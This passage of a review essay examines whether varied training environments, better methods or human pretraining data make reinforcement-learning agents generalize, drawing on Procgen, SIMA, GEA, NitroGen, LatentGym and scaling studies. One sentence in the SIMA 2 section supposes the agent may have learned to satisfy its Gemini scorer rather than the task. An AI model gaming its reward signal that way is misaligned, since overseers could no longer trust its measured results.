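IDAAC's scores date from 2021 and may not be the current limit. Researchers still use the 200-level test to evaluate new ideas, including a different way of summarising image features in *Impoola* (2025), networks based on curved geometry in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and a more stable form of Q-learning in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that PPO's training and test scores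 still differ significantly in every game.

Ranking methods by scores from different papers would be unreliable. Keshari examined the code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on held-out levels. Six of those eleven report a running average taken while the agent is still learning, so their scores do not measure any single finished agent. The scores aren't wrong, but small differences between papers may come from the testing method.

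### A worst-case limit

Better methods cannot succeed in every possible family of environments. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, proved that finding a general policy can be impossibly expensive even when the environments look very similar. Their main theorem makes the learner's job easy in several ways:

- All the environments have the same situations and actions, and each action always leads to the same next situation.
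- Only the rewards differ, by about 1/H at any step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The total reward is never more than 1.
- A single policy earns the best possible total in every environment.
- The learner already has a fast way to solve any one environment by itself.
- Drawing new environments costs nothing, and the learner can try any action in any situation without first having to reach it.

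Even so, some families of environments require a number of trials that grows at least as fast as

$$\min\left\{A^H,\ 2^d\right\}$$

where A is the number of actions and d is how many numbers describe a situation and an action. With two actions, 50 steps and d of at least 50, this is around 10<sup>15</sup> trials. The learner needs that many to have an even chance of finding a policy whose average reward is within a quarter of a point of the best simple policy's.

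The proof uses environments shaped like a tree, where every sequence of actions is a different path. The learner can quickly find a good path in any one environment, but small differences in the rewards make it hard to find the path that is good in all of them. In the worst case, the learner has to check nearly every path.

This result weakens the case that a sufficiently good algorithm will always generalize from similar environments. It doesn't support the view that breadth is the answer either, because the theorem is about the number of trials rather than the number of levels, and a learner could still fail even if it could draw unlimited environments without using up trials.

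Malik and colleagues also found conditions under which the number of trials needed to generalize grows only moderately with the length of the episode. One policy must be nearly the best from every situation, not only from the start of the episode, and the environments must still respond to actions in the same predictable way. Even then the guarantee is loose. With 100 steps and 15 actions, it requires about 11 million sampled environments for each step to come within 0.1 of the best average reward with 95% confidence.

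Procgen levels have many regularities that a network can use, and the games are not designed to hide a general policy. The theorem is therefore consistent with the gains from IDAAC and EDE. It implies that those gains depend on the structure of the games, so they may not carry over to a different family of tasks.

### Gains within one generator

These methods achieved their Procgen gains on new levels from the same generator as the training levels, so the sceptics can accept the results and keep their main objection. Backgrounds vary between levels, which gives a better method evidence that they do not matter. The levels provide no such evidence about features that never change, such as the coin's position in CoinRun, so an agent that solves 94% of new levels may still run past a coin in the middle of a level.

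In principle, Ghosh's argument applies here too. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" both fit the training levels, so an agent that accounted for both possible goals would pick up the coin on its way to the end. LEEP would probably not learn to do this. Its four policies train on different samples of levels, but the coin is at the far right in every level, so training is unlikely to make the policies treat the coin differently.

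Raileanu and Fergus also tested IDAAC on simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, with videos playing in the background. IDAAC outperformed PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC on videos not used in training. But the training backgrounds also varied, and the task stayed the same.

In another small experiment, Jiang and colleagues changed the rules between training and testing. Agents learned to cross a 7-by-7 grid, then faced a test in which wind had a 40% chance of blowing them two squares off course, which had never happened in training. All the agents did worse than before, but the one that sought out actions it had rarely tried again did better than the one that explored only by acting at random now and then. During training, it had practised in squares it didn't need to visit, so it had a better idea of what to do when the wind blew it there.

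## The view that human data does the work of breadth

Every agent in the CoinRun and Procgen experiments started with random weights. Before it could play well, it had to learn from the game's pixels that some patches of colour are objects, that an object is the same thing wherever it appears, and that touching certain objects ends the episode. People who think human data can substitute for variety believe that much of the training went into lessons like these, and that CoinRun agents needed 4,000 levels because they started from nothing. They think an agent that had already learned about objects, space and purpose from human text, pictures or play might need far fewer.

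Hilton and colleagues' analysis of networks trained on CoinRun fits this account, since the agents seem to have used some of the extra levels to learn to see objects. But an agent that already recognises walls might still need to train on thousands of mazes to learn how to search them.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. Forty people played a small platform game without instructions and finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures instead of familiar pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A learning agent trained from scratch with a curiosity bonus took about 4 million actions to solve either version.

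For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player must pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They made versions that changed how the game looked or how its ladders worked but kept the layout and shortest route the same. They recruited 120 new players for each version.

| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
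| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space is disguised and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
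| All these visual cues are hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did. Hiding which things were objects slowed people even more, so expecting anything that stands out to be worth investigating seems to matter more than knowing what keys are for. With every visual cue hidden, many players gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve this version only by memorising it. Zhang and colleagues' agents also handled a small set of mazes by memorising them.

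To check whether the altered pictures were simply harder for anyone to process, Dubey and colleagues tested the learning agent on altered versions of the small game, since the large one was too hard for it. Hiding the objects' meanings, the objects themselves or the difference between platforms and empty space had no significant effect on the agent. But it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its convolutional network tends by design to treat matching patterns the same way. Even an agent trained from scratch therefore starts with a little knowledge, supplied by the network's designers.

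Given these results, it is misleading to compare a person's minute of play with an agent's millions of actions as if both were beginners. But visual knowledge probably explains only part of the difference. Hiding all the cues made people about eleven times slower, whereas the agent needed over 1,300 times as many actions as people in the small game, and still about 600 times as many when that game had meaningless textures. The players still knew other useful things, such as that objects fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Turning gravity sideways or reversing the keys raised the average time to about three minutes. People may also be better learners, but this experiment could not test that.

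The study also provides no direct evidence about breadth, because each player learned only one level. It shows that prior knowledge helps players learn a single level faster, but not that it reduces the number of levels they need to learn before they can play new ones.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A player that moved at random found hidden rewards and earned almost four times as much.

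### SIMA and the game left out of training

DeepMind's SIMA learned by imitating recordings of people playing in more than ten 3D environments, including commercial games such as *No Man's Sky* and *Valheim* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*). The agent sees the screen, receives a written instruction such as "collect wood", and controls the game with a keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly on tasks that take less than about ten seconds. Some of its vision components had already been trained on captioned images and video.

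To test transfer, the researchers trained additional agents, each on all the environments but one, and tested each agent on the environment left out, without further training. They compared its scores with those of a specialist trained only on that environment. The agents tested this way almost always did better than an agent that received no instructions, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist.

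Most of these tests were flawed because the vision components might have trained on images from the missing environment. *Goat Simulator 3* did not have this problem, and the newcomer still did about as well there as the specialist. That is impressive for an agent that had never played the game, but the specialist was fairly easy to match, since the researchers had relatively little recorded play from this game. In general, newcomers were better at common skills such as walking down a hill, while specialists were better at skills specific to their game.

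SIMA's results also count against the idea that human data removes the need for breadth. The main agent, trained on many environments, outperformed the specialists by 67% on average, although the specialists had the same pretrained vision components. Human play from other games evidently helped, even when the agent already had human play from the game itself. The main agent also had more data in total, so its advantage may not come from variety alone.

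A version of the agent without pretrained vision did worse overall, although the difference was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments. Even the full agent succeeded 34% of the time on a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, which it had trained on, compared with 60% for experienced players.

### SIMA 2 and a model that already knows about campfires

The first SIMA learned the meaning of its instructions from game recordings alone. It had seen campfires in training but struggled to find one in *ASKA*, a Viking survival game with a different visual style. Its successor is built on Gemini, Google's large model trained on text and images. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the new agent looked around, identified a possible campfire in the distance, and walked to it.

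SIMA 2 is a small version of Gemini that was fine-tuned on human play from seven commercial games and three research environments, then trained further with reinforcement learning in the same environments. The held-out tests were *ASKA* and 50 Minecraft tasks from the MineDojo benchmark. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft it completed 26 of the 50 kinds of task, while the first SIMA completed two. Each kind had 15 starting configurations and a single success was apparently enough to count, so 26 out of 50 is not a 52% success rate.

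People new to these games also struggled, succeeding on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of *ASKA* tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The researchers warned against reading much into the comparison with the agent, since people often ran out of time while the agent more often failed by exploring badly.

Minecraft is also an easy test of transfer for a model trained on the internet, which has many Minecraft pages and videos. *ASKA* is a better test because it was released to the public only in 2024.

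Knowledge from text and images was of little use until the model had learned to act. Without fine-tuning on gameplay, the small Gemini model succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable effort to write good prompts. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But the gap between 7% and SIMA 2's nearly human scores in the same environments suggests that human text and images could not replace practice, even if they made it more useful.

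Bolton and colleagues then let SIMA 2 practise in *ASKA* without human demonstrations from that game. On a fixed set of tasks, Gemini scored videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on the scored attempts. It scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks at the start and on all of them by the end, when its average was higher than that of experienced players. Gemini's scores were both the training signal and the final measure, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever Gemini scores highly. But in a separate run, in which Gemini also generated the tasks, the trained agent got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour.

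This is probably the most useful result for anyone hoping to build fewer environments. Nobody had to write a reward function or design a sequence of lessons for *ASKA*, although developers did have to make the game itself.

### Pretrained weights or more domains?

*From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) compared the effects of pretrained weights and of training on more domains. Its Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) starts from LLaVA-OneVision, a language model that can also process images. GEA first learned from 2.2 million recordings of successful play and robot control, covering Atari, Procgen, BabyAI, simulated homes, robot arms and phone apps. It then learned by reinforcement in three of these environments, including Procgen.

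The full agent, with 7 billion parameters, reached 44% of expert performance on new Procgen levels, compared with 25% for an earlier network trained on Procgen alone. The full agent's training data included all sixteen games, so only the levels were new.

To compare starting points, the researchers trained a version with 500 million parameters on about a third of the recordings, without reinforcement learning. They kept the network's design the same and changed which parts began with pretrained weights. They also trained fully pretrained networks on one domain at a time. In the table, Procgen scores are percentages of expert performance, and the other scores are success rates. In Habitat Pick, a simulated robot picks up a named object in an unfamiliar house. CALVIN uses a simulated robot arm.

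| Pretrained parts | Training data | Procgen | BabyAI | Habitat Pick | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language | all domains | 24.5 | 84.7 | 57.0 | 48.0 |
| Vision and language | one domain | 23.7 | 82.1 | 54.5 | 35.5 |
| Vision only | all domains | 24.5 | 70.6 | 34.5 | 13.0 |
| Language only | all domains | 7.6 | 49.4 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| None | all domains | 7.4 | 44.4 | 9.0 | 0.0 |

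Pretrained weights more than tripled the Procgen score, while adding all the other domains raised it by less than a point. When Szot and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, Procgen scores had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the gain from the other domains could easily be chance. The other domains made a large difference only in CALVIN, probably because they included a lot of robot-arm data.

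This is the best evidence for the human-data view among these game agents. In Procgen, the whole benefit of pretraining came from the vision component, which had learned from web images. Pretrained language weights added nothing there, but they clearly helped in BabyAI and the two robot tasks. A version of Gato pretrained only on images and text had given more mixed results.

The comparison puts the network without pretraining at a disadvantage, because it had to learn to process images from a reduced set of recordings and might have caught up if given more. GEA also still depended on the from-scratch training that human data is supposed to make unnecessary, since its Procgen recordings came from PPO agents that had each learned a single game by reinforcement learning.

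### A thousand games on video

SIMA's makers had to pay people to play. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) found a cheaper source of human play in online videos whose creators show a picture of their gamepad on the screen, with the pressed buttons lit up. They trained a program to read the buttons and joysticks from this picture, and it identified button states correctly in 96% of frames on average. They ended up with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, and trained a network of about 500 million parameters to imitate the players.

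The data is somewhat less varied than the number of games suggests. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each and together supply over a third of the data, and action role-playing games account for 35% of the hours.

The researchers tested transfer on two games, leaving each out of training in turn. They fine-tuned the network on a limited amount of play from the omitted game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch on the same play with the same computing budget. The earlier training raised the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These gains are relative, so a 25% improvement could mean completing 50% of tasks instead of 40%.

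In the role-playing game, with 30 hours of play for fine-tuning, the gain was 52% for combat and 25% for navigation, but only 5% for tasks that involved the game's own mechanics. The network had learned what games have in common from a thousand other games, but it still had to learn the rest from the new one. SIMA agents new to a game had shown the same pattern.

This is evidence of transferable skill, as Magne and colleagues say, but it supports the advocates of breadth at least as much as the advocates of human data, because the earlier training data was both human and extremely varied. Comparing NitroGen with a network trained on 40,000 hours from only ten games would show how much the other 990 games contributed, since both networks would have had the same amount of human data.

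### Knowledgeable models that did not learn from experience

If human data gives a model most of what it needs, a model trained on much of the internet should quickly notice when a new series of tasks follows a simple pattern. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven text-based games. A model plays ten rounds in a row that share a hidden regularity. Its weights stay fixed, but it can look back at the earlier rounds.

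In one series, the model had to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and was told after each guess whether the answer was higher or lower. Halving the range each time takes up to ten guesses. But the answer was always 592, 781 or 926, so a player who noticed this could guess 781 first and need at most two guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 began by halving the full range in every round the researchers show, including the ninth. In another series, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that all the earlier answers had been far below the top of the range, then guessed the midpoint first anyway. GPT-4o had similar trouble. Sometimes the models did worse when the researchers told them the full pattern, because they applied it too rigidly.

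In a single game, a well-read player would halve the range, so the models' knowledge may have held them back, much as the princess misled the human players. None of the three models is among the strongest of late 2026, and newer ones may adapt better. The failures still show that broad human knowledge was not enough to make these models reliable at in-context adaptation, which DeepMind trained AdA to do with a vast pool of tasks.

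Mittal and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on whole series of rounds, so it got more reward if it used early rounds to do better in later ones. The table gives the total reward over ten rounds. In Secretary, the model sees candidates one at a time and must decide when to accept one.

| Game | No extra training | Trained on the other three games | Trained on this game | Trained on all four |
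|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.97 | 3.57 | 6.28 | 7.92 |
| Hangman | 4.68 | 5.65 | 7.25 | 8.55 |
| Word ladder | 4.58 | 5.15 | 8.80 | 8.89 |
| Secretary | 4.76 | 4.84 | 7.19 | 9.54 |

Training on the other three games improved performance on every held-out game, by 14% on average. This gain was smaller than the gain from training on the game itself: 38% as large in Hangman, 18% in number guessing and 3% in Secretary. In Hangman, the trained model did better mainly because it scored higher in the first round, about 0.55 compared with 0.36, so some of the transfer was not adaptation.

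The last column is hard to reconcile with the view that human data makes breadth unnecessary. Adding three other games to the training raised the average score by 19% over training on one game, even though the model started with a huge amount of human knowledge.

### Prior knowledge, network size and training data

The game agents that start from human data do transfer skills to new games, and most of the earlier from-scratch agents never faced so hard a test. But each comparison that might credit prior knowledge also changed something else:

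| Comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|
| SIMA with and without pretrained vision | The design of the vision network |
| SIMA 2 and SIMA | The whole network, the recordings, and the addition of reinforcement learning |
| GEA with and without pretrained weights | The total amount of training, counting what produced the weights |
| NitroGen and the same network from scratch | The amount and variety of play |

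Network size makes the effect of human data especially hard to isolate, because pretrained models tend to be large, and size helps even without human data, as it did in CoinRun. Szot and colleagues found that larger versions of GEA did better, while models of similar size from different families, pretrained on different web data, did about equally well. This suggests that size mattered more than the exact choice of human data. But all of those models were pretrained, so the result cannot show how well a large network would do without human data.

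None of these experiments measured how many levels or games a pretrained agent needs compared with one trained from scratch. Szot and colleagues came closest, but they varied the number of domains, not the number of levels within a domain. A direct test would repeat the CoinRun experiment with pretrained and random weights, at two network sizes, and measure how many training levels each agent needs to solve 95% of new ones. A third set of agents could be pretrained for equally long on generated images and text, to separate the benefit of human knowledge from that of extra training. The test would need a new game, because public web pages and code have described CoinRun since 2018, including where to find the coin.

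## Whether more layouts, more goals or more rule sets matter most

Proponents of the five views often disagree because they count different things as breadth. CoinRun agents trained on more layouts, XLand agents mainly on more goals, and Gato on more domains. A sceptic can be right that thousands of extra levels taught an agent nothing new, and an enthusiast can be right that variety produced general skill, if they mean different kinds of variety.

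### The arithmetic of AdA's task pools

The larger of the two task pools in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* had 125 times as many tasks as the smaller one, but only 12.5 times as many worlds and 10 times as many games. DeepMind could have reached the larger pool's total of 25 billion tasks by combining 500,000 worlds with the smaller pool's 50,000 games, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to what an agent had the chance to learn.

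Both pools used the same shapes, colours and relations. Every object in XLand 2.0 has one of four shapes (wall, cube, sphere or pyramid) and one of three colours. A goal is one of four relations (touching, near, hold or see) between two things, or the negation of one. By a rough count, that allows 500 single-player goals. If the generator used them equally often, each goal appeared in about 100 games in the smaller pool and about 1,000 in the larger one.

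The smaller pool therefore already contained nearly every part many times. The larger pool added more terrain and new arrangements of the same parts. Agents trained on the larger pool still did better on held-out tasks, so either the terrain helped or the agents depended partly on arrangements they had practised.

### Learning the parts instead of the combinations

Suppose a task has a chain of four production rules, each with one of 500 possible conditions. There are then 500<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup>, possible chains. An agent that stored a separate response to each chain would meet only a small fraction of them in training, but one that learned to recognise each condition and to work through a chain one rule at a time would need to meet only the 500 conditions. If it also learned the words in those conditions separately, such as "yellow", "sphere" and "near", it would need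 only eleven words and "not".

This saving depends on every part appearing in training, as AdA's failure at the pushing task Spacer Tool showed. Letting AdA watch a person complete the first attempt at some test tasks sometimes helped a lot, but it could not make up for experience missing from training.

Training also has to vary the parts separately, which CoinRun's levels did not do because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Some parts change when they are combined, so a person who can lift a cup and knows what a piano is still cannot lift a piano.

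### Lifting, putting and "not"

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, tested when agents can recombine what they have learned. Their agent started from random weights and followed short written instructions in a simulated 3D room. It learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. When the researchers told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only lifted those objects before. Lifting works in nearly the same way for every object in this room, which makes it easy to combine with objects the agent has only learned to find.

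Instructions containing "not" were much harder for the agent. It was shown two objects and given an instruction such as "find a box" or "find something that is not a box". It trained on positive instructions about every object but on negative instructions about only 6, 40 or 100 of them, and was then tested on negative instructions about the rest. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with new words |
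|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After training with six words, the agent usually went to the object it should have avoided. Hill and colleagues suspected that it had learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects it had practised with, which would not help with a new word. After training with 100 words, it had learned something much closer to the general meaning of "not". The extra variety was simply more words, and it made the agent better at applying "not" to new ones.

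The agent's viewpoint mattered too. In a smaller version of the putting task, with ten objects, agents practised putting three of them on a bed and then had to do the same with the other seven. They succeeded 40% of the time in a flat grid world seen from above, and 63% in the 3D room. When the researchers kept the grid world picture centred on the agent, success rose to 60% with the same goals and rules. The centred view probably made it easier for the agent to reuse what it had learned in one part of the room in another.

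In another comparison, a network that chose between two objects from a single still image was right 80% of the time on new combinations of colour and shape. An agent that could walk up to the objects was right every time. The agent saw them from many angles, a kind of variety that a count of layouts, goals or rule sets would not include.

### Changing one kind of variety at a time

Seth and colleagues built their grid world so that they could separately adjust three kinds of variety: the layout, the objects that fill each role in a recipe, and the recipe's structure, meaning which steps depend on which others. They trained agents from scratch with different amounts of one kind of variety, then tested them on held-out examples of the same kind and measured how far their success rate dropped.

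More variety of any kind made the drop smaller. With many structures, agents also seemed to learn much better, and practice on new structures then improved their performance on the old ones. Extra layouts and objects had neither effect, as far as was visible. The researchers' explanation is that an agent can reuse the same order of steps when the walls or objects change, but needs a different order for each new structure.

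This is good evidence that agents learn something from goals with different structures that they do not learn from new layouts. It does not show whether practice with many layouts prepares an agent for new structures, because each test used the kind of variety the agent had practised. It also does not cover new rule sets, since the same two objects always combine in the same way.

Which layouts an agent sees can matter more than how many. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trained agents to keep robots from blocking one another. With PPO, agents trained on one layout succeeded in 34.3% of tests. Adding a second layout, with no extra training steps, raised this to 57.9%. Agents trained on the first layout and three others full of conflicts succeeded in 9.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact sizes of these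 differences are unreliable.

### The argument for putting rule sets first

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that general agents will need many rule sets, and that more experience or more tasks under one rule set will not be enough. (This Zhang is not the first author of the 2018 maze study.) They define an environment as an executable set of rules, which determines what the agent can do and observe, how the world responds and what feedback it gives. They then separate three ways of adding training data:

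- **More trajectories:** further attempts at much the same tasks.
- **More tasks:** new goals, constraints or starting conditions under the same rules.
- **More environments:** new actions, dynamics, observations or feedback.

By these definitions, CoinRun's 10,000 levels and the original XLand's millions of tasks count as more tasks rather than new environments. AdA's production rules change how the world responds, so they seem to count as new environments.

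Zhang, Kong and colleagues argue formally that training on many tasks in one environment improves an agent's average result there, but does not in general produce the best agent for a range of environments, because its results elsewhere may differ. That is true, but it does not show how much a new rule set helps compared with spending the same effort on new tasks, or that training under a thousand rule sets prepares an agent for the next one. They support their position with definitions and examples of recent projects, without an experiment that compares the three kinds of data. They also accept that more goals in one environment may bring most of the practical benefit when an agent will always work under the same rules.

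A task can be hard to distinguish from its environment. A hidden production rule could count as a new rule of the world, or equally as part of the starting state in one large environment whose fixed rule is to apply whatever production rules the task contains. On the second description, AdA trained under a single rule set. People who agree about all of AdA's scores could therefore still disagree about whether DeepMind varied the rules.

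### What new environments are worth to a pretrained agent

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured the value of different kinds of variety for language models that learn to use tools, write code and operate websites. They increased one kind at a time, and except when they varied the number of attempts, they kept the amount of training nearly constant. They then fitted the results to a power law:

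$$L = K D^{-\alpha} + L_\infty$$

Here L is minus the logarithm of the success rate, D is the amount of one kind of data, K is a constant and L<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that remains however much of that data the model gets. A larger exponent α means performance improves faster. The table's last column converts each exponent into the share of the removable loss that disappears when D grows tenfold.

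| What increases | Exponent | Removed by a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Worlds, such as code repositories or apps | 0.44 | 64% |
| Structures, meaning tools, dynamics or feedback | 0.28 | 48% |
| Tasks | about 0.26 | 45% |
| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 22% |
| Random seeds, with all else fixed | 0.07 | 15% |

In one direct comparison on software tasks, models trained on 64 variants of a single repository solved 18.0% of tasks in unseen repositories, while models trained on eight variants of each of eight repositories solved 26.1%. In mathematics and coding, the researchers also found that extra tasks brought almost no benefit when there were few environments.

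These results support the idea that new environments help more than further practice in old ones, but they only partly support the idea that rule sets matter most. Zhang, Kong and colleagues' rule sets are closest to what He and colleagues call structures, and new structures helped about as much as new tasks. The largest gains came from new worlds, but a new world, such as another software repository, can have the same tools and feedback as an old one. In mathematics and coding, where all the training took place in one world, structures had an exponent of 0.41 and clearly helped more than tasks. Sceptics about breadth can also point out that the software tests used unseen repositories, so practice with more repositories would be expected to help most.

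Adding random seeds helps the language models much less than adding levels helped agents trained from scratch. In CoinRun, sixteen times as many levels cut the larger network's failures on new levels from 15% to 2%. With an exponent of 0.07, sixteen times as many seeds would remove only about 18% of the removable loss. The language models may already have learned from human data much of what CoinRun agents had to learn from extra levels, though the tasks and tests also differ.

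*Witness* (2026) suggests the same. It took a model that could already complete some levels of several puzzle games and trained it on one fixed set of levels per game. The model also improved on new levels with the same rules, so the researchers decided to concentrate on variety in rules. They did not compare it with a model trained on more levels, so more levels might still have helped.

Exponents measure the effect of proportional increases, which can have very different costs. A tenfold increase means finding 90 more repositories when starting from 10, but writing 90,000 more tasks when starting from 10,000. He and colleagues estimated that a new structure cost $4.10 to generate and a new task $0.18. At those prices, tasks were usually the better purchase. New worlds gave the most improvement per dollar as long as each cost less than about $40, but the researchers thought a repository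 with working tests probably costs more.

### Forecasts that depend on breadth

After DeepMind announced XLand in 2021, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner wanted to know how far anyone could extrapolate from it. They proposed training agents on generated environments of increasing complexity and measuring how much computing power the agents needed to reach a fixed level of skill on unseen tasks. They would vary the numbers of possible states, games and actions separately, either in XLand or in a two-dimensional world that has similar goals but takes little computing power to run.

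A simple count shows why the answer could matter so much. An agent that learned a separate action for every combination of state and game would have to choose among

$$|A|^{|S| \times |G|}$$

policies, where |A|, |S| and |G| are the numbers of actions, states and games. With two actions, ten states and three games, there are about a billion policies. A fourth game raises the number to about a trillion. The proposers expected this to exaggerate the difficulty severely, because agents can use what different states and games have in common. How severely depends on how well agents learn the parts, and their experiments would have helped to measure that.

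One commenter on the proposal wanted an exchange rate between the number of different problems and the amount of data on each. The exponents of He and colleagues come close to this, but they may not apply to agents that start from random weights. The commenter also objected that nobody had a good definition of diversity, and suggested starting with data from small random programs, because a researcher would know exactly how many programs had produced it. Another commenter feared that such research would speed up AI development more than it improved forecasts. The proposers replied that if forecasts change few people's plans, they are unlikely to speed up development much either.

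In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) forecast that developers would train models on thousands of diverse environments, and that those models would adapt to entirely new tasks after a few examples, as GPT-3 had done with language. Their company, Mechanize, sells training environments, so it would profit if developers acted on the forecast.

They estimated that this would take tasks worth about 10,000 years of human work. They started from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of nonstop work. Using a thousand times as much computing power in the same way would require about 6,000 years of tasks. They rounded this up to 10,000 because the details of future training are uncertain.

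This calculation estimates the amount of training, not its variety. The estimate would be the same whether the ten thousand years of tasks came from a hundred environments or a million. The claim about general skill comes from the comparison with GPT-3, and Barnett and colleagues do not measure how skill grows with the number of environments.

Barnett and colleagues' main proposal for producing so many tasks is to have models copy existing software from a detailed specification. A program can then check each copy against the original. How much breadth these tasks would add depends on how breadth is defined. Each program could count as a new world in He and colleagues' sense, while the tools, the feedback and the kind of goal might stay the same. Barnett and colleagues doubted that copying software would teach models to manage or plan well outside software.

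### An experiment that could separate the views

A useful experiment would train three groups of agents on equal numbers of tasks, adding layouts for one group, goals for another and rule sets for the third. Researchers could start each group with 10 layouts, 10 goals and 10 rule sets, which make 1,000 tasks. They would then raise that group's component to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 and leave the other two at 10, so that each group would have a million tasks at the largest size.

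Two more groups would test other claims. One would spend half its training in ten different simulators, and the other would meet an otherwise missing kind of rule in 2% of its training tasks. With the starting group, that makes twelve. The researchers would train every group for the same number of steps, with and without pretraining on human data, and with both a standard and an improved learning method. Five runs of each version would make 240 runs. The XLand-MiniGrid paper reports that a simple agent can train for a trillion steps in under 40 hours on eight chips. At that speed, 240 runs of 10 billion steps would take about four days, though larger networks and slower simulators would take much longer.

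The researchers would test all the agents on new layouts, new combinations of familiar rules, and kinds of rule that the generator never produces. For example, if every rule in training took effect on contact, a test might include an object that changes after a delay. People who had not seen the generator would write the tests with new kinds of rule. Each agent would get ten attempts, so that the researchers could score both its first attempt and its improvement.

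| View | Expected result |
|---|---|
| A vast task space produces general skill | Agents without pretraining keep getting better at unfamiliar kinds of rule as goals or rule sets increase, especially over several attempts |
| Training across many domains produces general skill | Agents that spend half their training in other simulators handle unfamiliar kinds of rule better than agents that stay in one |
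| Breadth helps only within the generator's range | Each kind of variety helps with tests of the same kind, but unfamiliar kinds of rule stay difficult until a few training tasks include them |
| Better methods reduce the breadth needed | The improved method does as well with 100 layouts, goals or rule sets as the standard one does with 1,000 or more |
| Human data does the work of breadth | Pretrained agents do well with only 10 of each and gain little from more, while the others struggle with unfamiliar kinds of rule however varied their training |

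Some of these results could occur together. For example, a better learning method might need fewer rule sets but still fail at every kind of rule absent from training. Failure with 10,000 rule sets would not quite show that more rule sets do not help, because AdA's larger network gained more from the bigger pool than its smaller one did. The researchers would first need to repeat the largest groups with a bigger network.
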